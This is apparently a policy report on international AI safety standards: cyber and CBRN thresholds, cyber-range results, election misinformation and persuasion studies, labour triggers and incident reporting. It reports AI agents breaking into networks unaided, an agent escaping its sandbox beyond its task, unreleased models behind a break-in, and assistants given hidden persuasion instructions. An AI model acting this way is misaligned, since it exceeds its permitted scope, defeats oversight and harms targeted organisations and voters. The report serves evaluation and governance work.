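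Leading developers have already written thresholds in documents such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The 2025 versions defined these thresholds in terms that cannot be directly converted into one another. OpenAI asked whether a model meaningfully helped novices create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asked whether it significantly helped people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and also deploy it. Google DeepMind asked how much additional severe-scale harm to expect from actors with low to medium resources.

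Under these definitions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could accept every number in the 2025 laboratory trial and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The trial came close to OpenAI's wording because its participants were mostly undergraduates trying to produce something, although the comparison group had the internet of 2025 rather than that of 2021. It stopped well short of deployment, so it could not show whether a model met Anthropic's definition. Applying Google DeepMind's definition would also require estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and how many casualties each attack would cause.

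The mismatch over hacking was greater. One of OpenAI's criteria for its top tier, "Critical", is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed hacking as a capability that needed investigation. A model's hacking ability could therefore have put it in OpenAI's top tier without crossing any threshold at Anthropic.

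Outsiders also cannot tell from a crossed threshold what the company will do. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and then released them with tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The release may have been reasonable, but someone who saw only the rating might have expected OpenAI to withhold the models.

The working groups should not try to merge these texts. They could write a common threshold in terms that a laboratory can check, such as the participants' level of training, the tools that the comparison group may use, the task, and the largest acceptable increase in success. Each developer would then state which of its tiers corresponds to the common threshold. Because developers can revise their frameworks at any time, they should repeat the statement after every revision.

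### Cyber tests, from single puzzles to whole networks

Cyber tests are easier to repeat than weapons trials because they run entirely on computers. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' success rate on such tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Irregular, a company that tests models, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that success on its hardest problems rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

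Other tests measure how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and move through without human help.

| Test | What the model has to do | Results in 2026 |
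|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks | Solve one difficult puzzle at a time | GPT-5.5 71%, Claude Mythos Preview 69% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | Leading US models 76% on average, Kimi K3 32% |
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended network in 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts, Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Break into a better defended network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

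The first row comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench, and the American average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the news site Forkast reported Kimi K3's result.

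The strongest result so far comes from Zero Energy, a range that UK AISI built with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier ranges had a planted route for attackers, but this one did not. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found their own way in. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost about $168 in computing, which would deter few criminals.

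The conditions favoured the models in some ways. UK AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 reports that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could avoid detection in a real company. In the next version, UK AISI will test break-ins from outside separately from movement within the network. The group should also test them separately, because defenders need to know which has become easier.

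### How quickly a cyber threshold goes out of date

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about half the doubling time it had estimated three months earlier. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. At the February rate, the length of task that models could handle would have slightly more than doubled during the five months of preparation.

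The cyber group would therefore need to start building the next range before models solved the current one. It should also word each threshold so that it still applies when the range is replaced. A threshold such as "completes The Last Ones" becomes useless once developers have trained on similar networks. The group could instead use "takes over a weakly defended company network without human help", which can be tested on a new range each year.

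A threshold may also need revision because the capability it covers has become easier to get. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed The Last Ones, so restricting access to it would have denied attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. A few months later, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, completed the same range once in ten attempts. The attack was just as dangerous as before, but withholding a closed model at that level no longer gave much protection. The group should review any threshold as soon as an open-weight model crosses it.

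Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Over two weeks, staff at UK AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. A rule that removed hacking ability from models would deny this kind of help to hospitals and small companies, while governments and criminals with their own models would still have it. For a closed model, it is usually better to control who can use its full hacking ability.

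A cyber standard could have two levels, illustrated here with invented figures. A model would reach the lower level if it took over a weakly defended network at least once in ten attempts. The developer would then have to show before release that its safeguards blocked such attacks. The model would reach the upper level if it broke into a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in at least once in twelve attempts. The developer could then offer the model's full cyber abilities only to vetted defenders, would have to monitor their use, and could not publish the weights.

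By this standard, Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 would be at the lower level, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at the upper one. OpenAI already does much of what the upper level would require by limiting the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users. Kimi K3 would have failed the lower level's requirements. The Decoder reports that when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from developing or carrying out attacks.

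### Open-weight models

Kimi K3's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, took a different approach with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the attack material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

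Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The removal probably offers little protection against a patient attacker, because someone who has downloaded the weights can try again as often as they like without being monitored.

Whether the filtering was enough depends on the threshold the group chooses. With a threshold of 85% on this test, Moonshot could have published the filtered version but not the unfiltered one. With a threshold of 50%, it could have published neither. The higher threshold gives developers a reason to filter, while the lower one gives the public more protection. A rule could combine the two by requiring filtering above 50% and forbidding publication above 85%, although an independent laboratory would have to run the test.

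Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro, at 81%, arguably gave attackers little new. Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible way to judge one release but a poor international rule, because each publication would raise the level that the next developer could match, and the least careful company would in effect set the limit for everyone. The working group's threshold should be an absolute level of ability that applies even when a more dangerous model is already available.

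Safeguards that a user can remove should not count towards passing. For an open-weight model, the group should test the version without safeguards and then try to restore what the developer filtered out. An institute could spend a fixed amount, say $100,000, retraining the model on attack material before testing it again. If K3.1 Pro's score returned to about 90%, the group would judge the model by that score. If it stayed near 81%, Moonshot would have evidence that its filtering withstands retraining.

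All this has to happen before the weights are published, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left outsiders 12 days. The standard could require 30 days' notice with access for testers, the same period that developers can offer voluntarily under the American executive order. A developer outside the forum could ignore the rule, so the group also needs to estimate how much time its restrictions on closed models are likely to gain.

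Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by several months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the lag at about seven months on The Last Ones. According to UK AISI, the lag was six to ten months in tests during 2025. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. A test of the same length on a range cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, although the cheaper models did not necessarily get as far. If vetted defenders use those months to find and repair weaknesses, a threshold on closed models is worthwhile even though open-weight models will later cross it.

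### Public standards, restricted annexes

Each standard should state publicly what harm it covers, how the test works, where the threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it, so that governments and companies know what rules to follow. The verdict on each model should also be public. The test tasks need more protection because a would-be attacker could learn from them. GCSP likewise expects some evaluations to be classified and others to be open for scientists around the world to use.

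Detailed results can be as sensitive as the tasks. An attacker who had a list of the steps where a model reliably helps with a weapon would know when to trust the model. For CBRN tests, the public version should therefore give only a level and the strength of the evidence. For cyber tests, the group can publish success rates, costs and conditions, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, and release the design of a cyber range once the range has been replaced.

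The institute that ran a test should keep the full record, with a second copy at an institute that the developer's government accepts. A single archive in the secretariat would be an obvious target for spies, and neither the United States nor China would send its most sensitive results there. The secretariat would instead hold the verdict and a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone later disputed the result, experts accepted by both sides could examine the original at the institute and use the code to check that it was unchanged.

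This system makes it harder for other members to challenge a verdict. An American institute might say that an American model had passed a weapons test and refuse to show anyone why. For biology and cyber tests, the forum should accept a verdict only after an institute from another country has repeated part of the test. China and the United States would probably not check each other's models at first, but both might accept checks by Singapore or another country with its own institute. Nuclear tests would remain an exception, and the forum should state in the public verdict that nobody outside the nuclear-weapon states has checked it.

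Institutes also need safe places to run the tests. UK AISI's recent publications include an October 2026 update on security changes to its evaluations and a report of unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during routine cyber testing. A laboratory should have to show that it can contain an agent before it receives the restricted annex or a model without safeguards.

### Models used only inside a company

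If thresholds applied only to released models, a developer could avoid them by keeping its strongest model for its own staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Employees and outside researchers are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

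An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July break-in at Hugging Face supports that view, since the models responsible had not been released. The standards should therefore cover internal models. Developers should have to test a model before they first connect it to the internet or use it in their own research, whichever comes first. The groups would learn that such a model existed from the notice that developers would give after a sharp fall in perplexity.

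Crossing a threshold should have different consequences for a model used only inside a company than for a public product. A few thousand employees are less likely to include a terrorist than millions of customers, so filters on biology questions matter less inside a company, and protecting the weights from theft matters more. But an agent that can break into hardened networks is dangerous wherever it runs. If a developer's internal model reaches the upper cyber level, the developer should keep it off the internet until another institute has checked its containment.

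Companies will object that outside testing could reveal research secrets. Testers could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only the scores and the records needed to support them. Gaining access to internal models is a harder problem, because the American order provides for access before release and these models may never be released. Unless the United States extended its voluntary agreements to cover internal use, the forum would not be able to test the best American models.

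### States without clearance or laboratories

Most council members would have no laboratory that could run these tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI and found them generally stronger in institutions than in technical evaluation or checking compliance. It recommends making testing tools and standard methods available to more countries.

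Experts from any member should be able to vote on the public part of a standard, because choosing which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept does not require access to secret tasks. Each constituency could nominate a few specialists to review the restricted part, and the host country and the institute holding the material would vet them. The specialists could read the restricted part on site and tell their constituency whether the test supported the verdict, without describing the tasks. If a vetting authority rejected a nominee, the constituency could choose someone else, and the secretariat would publish the number of rejections so members would notice a pattern.

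Members without laboratories should also be able to request a second test. If any three of them doubted a verdict, the forum would pay another institute to repeat the test. A dozen successful runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000 in computing, at about $168 each. Staff and secure premises would cost far more, so the forum should share existing laboratories before it builds new ones.

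New laboratories can enter cyber testing more easily than biological testing. A university in Nairobi could practise on a retired cyber range with an open-weight model, at little cost and without secret material, and later apply to repeat tests on current models. Biological testing requires protected facilities and people who can judge dangerous answers, so regional centres would make more sense than one in every country. Until those centres exist, an institute that tests models for weapons risks could reserve places on its team for visiting scientists from countries without such an institute, and the forum could pay their salaries from its test development budget.

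## Tests and thresholds for elections and labour

A model that can break into a hardened network can do it in any country, so every member of the forum can use the same test. Harm to elections and jobs depends much more on where and how people use a model. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline does damage only if voters ask it and act on the answer, and the right answer may differ from one county to the next. Job losses build up over months and depend on employers' decisions as well as the model's abilities.

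Governments judge harms to elections and labour differently. A country short of clerks may welcome software that replaces them, while one with many unemployed graduates may not. A foreign-funded campaign message may be illegal interference in one country and ordinary speech in another. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, suggest defining unacceptable risk according to each region's laws and politics, and including in incident reports local categories such as electoral manipulation.

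Most of the elections and labour groups' thresholds would be levels of observed harm at which they must start a review. They would seldom set limits on what a model can do. A review is much less disruptive than blocking a release, so these groups could act on weaker evidence than the CBRN and cyber groups.

### Wrong answers about voting

Several organisations tested chatbots before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared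 with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 voting questions for each of ten states in June. They judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. A Princeton audit that Bode and Groome (2026) describe in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* was more favourable, with most answers about 92% to 95% accurate. A study by the company Forum AI, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections.

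Much of the disagreement disappears once the definitions match:

| Source | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton audit, in Bode and Groome | Inaccurate answer about voting | About 5–8% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 12% |
| Gardner | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | The same, plus incomplete answers | 29% |
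| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Any factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

De la Fuente and colleagues treat only the 12% as liable to mislead voters. That probably understates the problem, because they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But they chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where models were most likely to be wrong, so the figures may be too high for the country as a whole.

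De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the apps that voters use. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude's website that directs American voters to a nonpartisan source of voting information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now showed deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials. A test in June would have missed that change. The elections group should therefore test the public apps and repeat the test in the last few weeks before a vote.

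Language is a larger problem for an international forum. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish answers were. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The gap may well be wider for voters who speak Kiswahili or Telugu, which are less widely used than Spanish.

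The models were better at rejecting false stories about elections. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on misleading claims, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots also mostly rejected falsehoods spread by foreign states, and did better than ordinary search results. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either. The elections group could therefore start with voting procedures, where models make more mistakes and the correct answer is usually set by law.

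The group could open a review when it is 95% confident that more than 2% of a chatbot's answers could cause a voter to lose their vote. In a test of 150 questions, the number de la Fuente and colleagues used per language, at least seven such answers (4.7%) would be needed to trigger a review. In a test of 1,000 questions, 29 would be enough. The developer would then have a week to correct the answers or direct voters to the official election website. The second remedy is easy, but fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 AI answers that the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined sent voters to their state's official site.

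Each country's election authority would supply the correct answers, but the group would have to check them against published law. Otherwise a government could announce a false deadline in opposition districts and use the forum to make chatbots repeat it.

The number of people at risk is still fairly small. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about voting logistics, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about one adult in 200 would have received bad advice. Some would have checked it elsewhere, and the errors would not necessarily favour one party. But a close local election can be decided by a smaller margin than that, and more people are likely to use chatbots in future elections.

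### Persuasion

Chatbots are good at changing people's minds when their operators instruct them to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

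In four later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people talked with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. AI had this advantage largely because it could deliver more information. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

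AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults. In one of them, people who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect on people's attitudes did not predict the effect on their behaviour, so a test that only measures opinions could miss part of the harm.

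Experiments on candidates are closer to an actual election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported their candidate and had a larger effect on opponents. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. If the elections group published such a finding during a campaign, it would probably be accused of taking sides.

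In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general assistant for eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

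The hidden campaign moved views by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign had less effect mainly because the assistant lacked opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

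If the hidden campaign affected only the 60% who did see one, the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. But the result does not rule out political harm, because the estimate of 1 percentage point has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could change a close election with a shift near the top of that range. The experiment also covered only one issue in one country.

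A limit on persuasive ability would be of little use, because frontier models would all exceed any low limit and small models might too. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o. A rule on deployment would be more useful. It would forbid companies to give a general assistant hidden instructions to promote a political position.

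Auditors could check this with pairs of test accounts that express opposite opinions. In the field experiment, people had roughly 80 conversations each, of which two or three mentioned basic income. If each account in a pair held 200 similar conversations, auditors could expect four to eight mentions per account. An assistant with the same secret instructions would argue against basic income to one account and for it to the other. Any such pattern would trigger a review, and the developer would have to show the group its instructions to the model.

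This test would also catch accidents and crude interventions. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A few dozen ordinary conversations might have revealed this.

### Covert influence campaigns

In a covert influence campaign, people hide who they are to change public opinion, often with fake accounts. Testers can assess part of this risk the same way they assess hacking, because it depends on what a model can do without human help. Before releasing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a multi-stage campaign. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the only models to complete more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged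 that they would still need substantial human direction.

Safeguards are less reliable over a long conversation. In Anthropic's simulations of people building a campaign step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. A campaign organiser could try again after a refusal, so the elections group should report how many attempts it takes to get help, as well as the average refusal rate.

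The group would depend on developers and social media companies to find out whether anyone is running such a campaign. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models. The group could open a review when two companies independently identify the same network of false accounts, and could ask other companies to search for it.

The review should consider only whether the network concealed who was behind it. If the group also ruled on whether the messages were true, governments would ask it to condemn their critics. Even the narrower question will cause trouble, because exiles may hide their names to protect themselves from the government they criticise. The group should therefore never tell a member state who is behind an account.

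### Measuring the effect on jobs

An exposure index estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) published one in 2025 that placed about a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% in the most exposed category. The share with some exposure was 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. These figures describe tasks that AI might do or help with and do not predict how many people will lose their jobs.

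Adoption surveys ask whether people or companies use AI, and their results depend heavily on the question. Surveys of companies can miss some use because employees may use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. A survey that counts anyone who used AI in the past year will give a much higher figure than one that counts daily users. The labour group would need every member to ask the same two or three questions before it could compare countries.

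Payroll records show whether employment has changed, but seldom why. In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of records from the American payroll company ADP. They found that since the spread of generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for company-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

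Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a more reassuring result for Denmark the same year in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average changes of more than one or two percent.

Both results could be correct. The Danish average covers workers of all ages who mostly already had jobs, while the American decline is among people at the start of their careers. Companies can stop hiring juniors without cutting anyone's pay or hours. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's. Neither study can settle what is happening now, because even at the slowest rate in the UN panel's report, the length of software tasks that agents can handle has doubled at least twice since mid-2025. The labour group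 would need new payroll data every quarter.

### A possible trigger for entry-level hiring

Entry-level hiring is a good early signal because it can fall before anyone is dismissed. In each country, the group could count new hires aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and compare them with hires of the same age in less exposed occupations that require similar education. If *E* is the number of hires in exposed jobs and *C* the number in the comparison group, the relative change since the base period is

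$$D_t = \frac{E_t / E_0}{C_t / C_0} - 1$$

where *t* is the current quarter and 0 is the base period. The group would open a review if *D* stayed below −10% for three quarters in a row.

Suppose exposed occupations hired 40,000 young people in the base quarter and now hire 32,000, while the comparison group has gone from hiring 60,000 to 57,000. Hiring has fallen 20% in the exposed occupations and 5% in the comparison group, so *D* is about −16%. If that lasted for three quarters, it would trigger a review.

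But the base quarter may have been unusual. If technology companies were hiring heavily that quarter and a normal figure for exposed occupations was 34,000, then 32,000 is only 6% below normal. *D* would be about −1%, and the end of a hiring boom would explain almost all of the supposed effect of AI. The group should use an average of several years as its base and publish the result for more than one base period.

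Higher interest rates could also cause a false alarm, because many exposed jobs are in software and finance, where companies cut hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. One check is whether hiring of older workers in the same occupations has also fallen. If it has fallen by 14% relative to the comparison group, young workers have done only about 2% worse than their older colleagues, which suggests an industry-wide problem. But AI could be replacing both age groups, so this check should inform the review without preventing it.

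Chance alone would produce many alarms if the group acted on a single quarter. If *D* normally varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points when AI has no effect, it would fall below −10% in about 2.3% of quarters. With 40 members, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60% every quarter. Three bad quarters in a row in a given country would be extremely unlikely if the quarters were independent, so the three-quarter rule removes most random noise. It does little about slow economic shocks, because a recession or a rise in interest rates can easily last three quarters.

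Companies may also move junior jobs abroad or rename them. If an American bank moves its trainee analyst jobs to India, *D* falls in the United States and may rise in India. An international group is well placed to notice this if both countries report their figures the same way. In countries where most people work informally, payroll records miss much of the labour market, so the group would have to use household surveys, which are slower and less precise.

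The trigger can also fail to go off when it should. If AI reduces hiring by 10% in both groups of occupations, *D* stays at zero. The working group should also publish the raw numbers, so that others can see a general decline.

A review would last 90 days. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of cuts in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI and at similar companies that did not. Developers could supply anonymous figures on which occupations use their models. If AI was a likely cause, the group could recommend measures such as wage subsidies for trainees. It would have no reason to restrict a particular model, since employers use many models and could easily switch.

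### Whether these groups belong in the forum

Those who want a narrow forum can point out that governments already agree most about weapons and cyberattacks. Adding elections and jobs would take up ministers' time and give them more issues to trade against each other. Under the Green Climate Fund's voting rule, for example, four Southern members could block a biological weapons threshold until they got a concession on employment. Amodei's list for the Security Council included neither elections nor jobs, and Stauffacher would leave most rules on content to individual states.

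Interference is a more serious danger for elections than for labour. A government could claim that a chatbot's criticism was foreign manipulation and ask the forum to have it removed. Democracies would also object if a committee that included their rivals reviewed political information during a campaign. The laboratory experiments show that AI can persuade people, but the field experiment gives a reason to doubt that hidden persuasion is yet a danger on the scale of an engineered virus.

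The case for a broad forum depends on what people outside the leading AI countries consider urgent. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that for many participants at a February meeting on AI governance, particularly those from the Global South, safety meant first of all existing harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of trust in institutions. Some warned that too much attention to frontier risks could obscure these harms. Countries in the Global South would gain little from a forum that asked their governments to enforce rules on models built elsewhere but ignored the harm those models did to their own people.

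This does not show that most states would refuse to join a narrower forum. The meeting brought together people from many kinds of organisations, and governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the UN Dialogue. China's new organisation, whose mandate emphasises capacity and cooperation, attracted 37 signatories. Many developing countries may care more about computing power and training than about a working group on elections. If so, an access programme would do more to persuade them to join, and the case for the elections and labour groups would have to rest on the quality of their work.

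The best compromise is to give the elections and labour groups advisory status. They would publish measurements, open reviews and make recommendations, but the council would not vote on their thresholds. Their reports would go to separate meetings of deputies, so that a dispute about a campaign could not delay a decision on weapons. A determined government could still link the subjects, but it would have less opportunity.

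The group could test voting information in a country only when its election authority asks. This would protect members from unwanted scrutiny, but governments that manipulate elections would be the least likely to ask. Researchers should therefore be free to use the group's published methods in any country without the forum's approval. The ban on hidden political instructions could apply everywhere, since it concerns how companies behave and does not require the group to judge a country's politics.

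The forum could leave most labour measurement to the ILO, which already works with governments, employers and unions. The labour group would then need only a few specialists to obtain usage data from developers and run the hiring trigger. Members could review both groups after three years and close either one if its reports had not changed what any government or developer did.

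## Defining an incident and setting the duty to report it

An AI agent that escapes its sandbox can be inside another company's systems the same day, and the incident cell can warn others only if someone reports the escape. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He thought a common reporting framework could grow into an international response centre.

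### Which events count

Wei and Heim (2026) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious incidents. It traces the confusion to three disagreements. Some definitions count only proven harm, while others include warning signs. Some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. Experts also disagree about whether gradual effects, such as job losses from automation, are incidents.

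The forum can leave gradual effects to the labour group, but misuse is harder to exclude. Other hospitals need a warning just as much when criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers as when an agent does it unprompted. However, AI-assisted fraud is so common that a small team could not read a report on every case. The cell should therefore accept misuse reports only when the harm is serious and a model appears to have done a substantial part of the work.

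The OECD uses two terms to cover both harm and warning signs. An "AI incident" causes harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident. The hazard category is very broad. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in its public monitor, records a company's warning about models it had not yet released. Including such warnings is reasonable for a research database, but the cell should not have to respond urgently to a press release.

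### Near misses and dangerous test results

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. Similarly, an AI developer whose agent almost escapes may be the only one that knows about a weakness in software its competitors also use.

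GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. The Future Society prefers voluntary channels for near misses and mandatory reports for severe incidents. Its participants worried that companies would file poor reports just to comply, but also expected purely voluntary systems to miss serious harms.

The forum could require a report when only one remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented a serious incident. For example, a developer would have to report if an agent got past its sandbox and the monitoring system, and an engineer happened to notice it. Reporting would be voluntary if the sandbox blocked a single forbidden command while other safeguards were still in place. This rule would keep the number of mandatory reports manageable, but developers would need to know which of their safeguards work independently.

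A dangerous test result is different from a near miss. If testers ask an agent to break out of a sandbox and it succeeds, the result should go to the cyber working group. An agent that breaks out to look up the answer to a maths problem should be reported to the incident cell, because testers asked it only to solve the problem. California's law makes a similar distinction by excluding deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The July break-in would count under this rule because the agents went beyond the systems the evaluation covered.

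OpenAI's September proposal, which Curi described, covers tests as well as released products, and the forum's rules should too. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover training and internal use, where companies often first see dangerous behaviour and can still correct it before release.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU has two reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

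Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the main rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so few companies are likely to be reporting under Article 73 yet. The European Commission has already published draft guidance and a reporting form, and tried to align them with the OECD's work.

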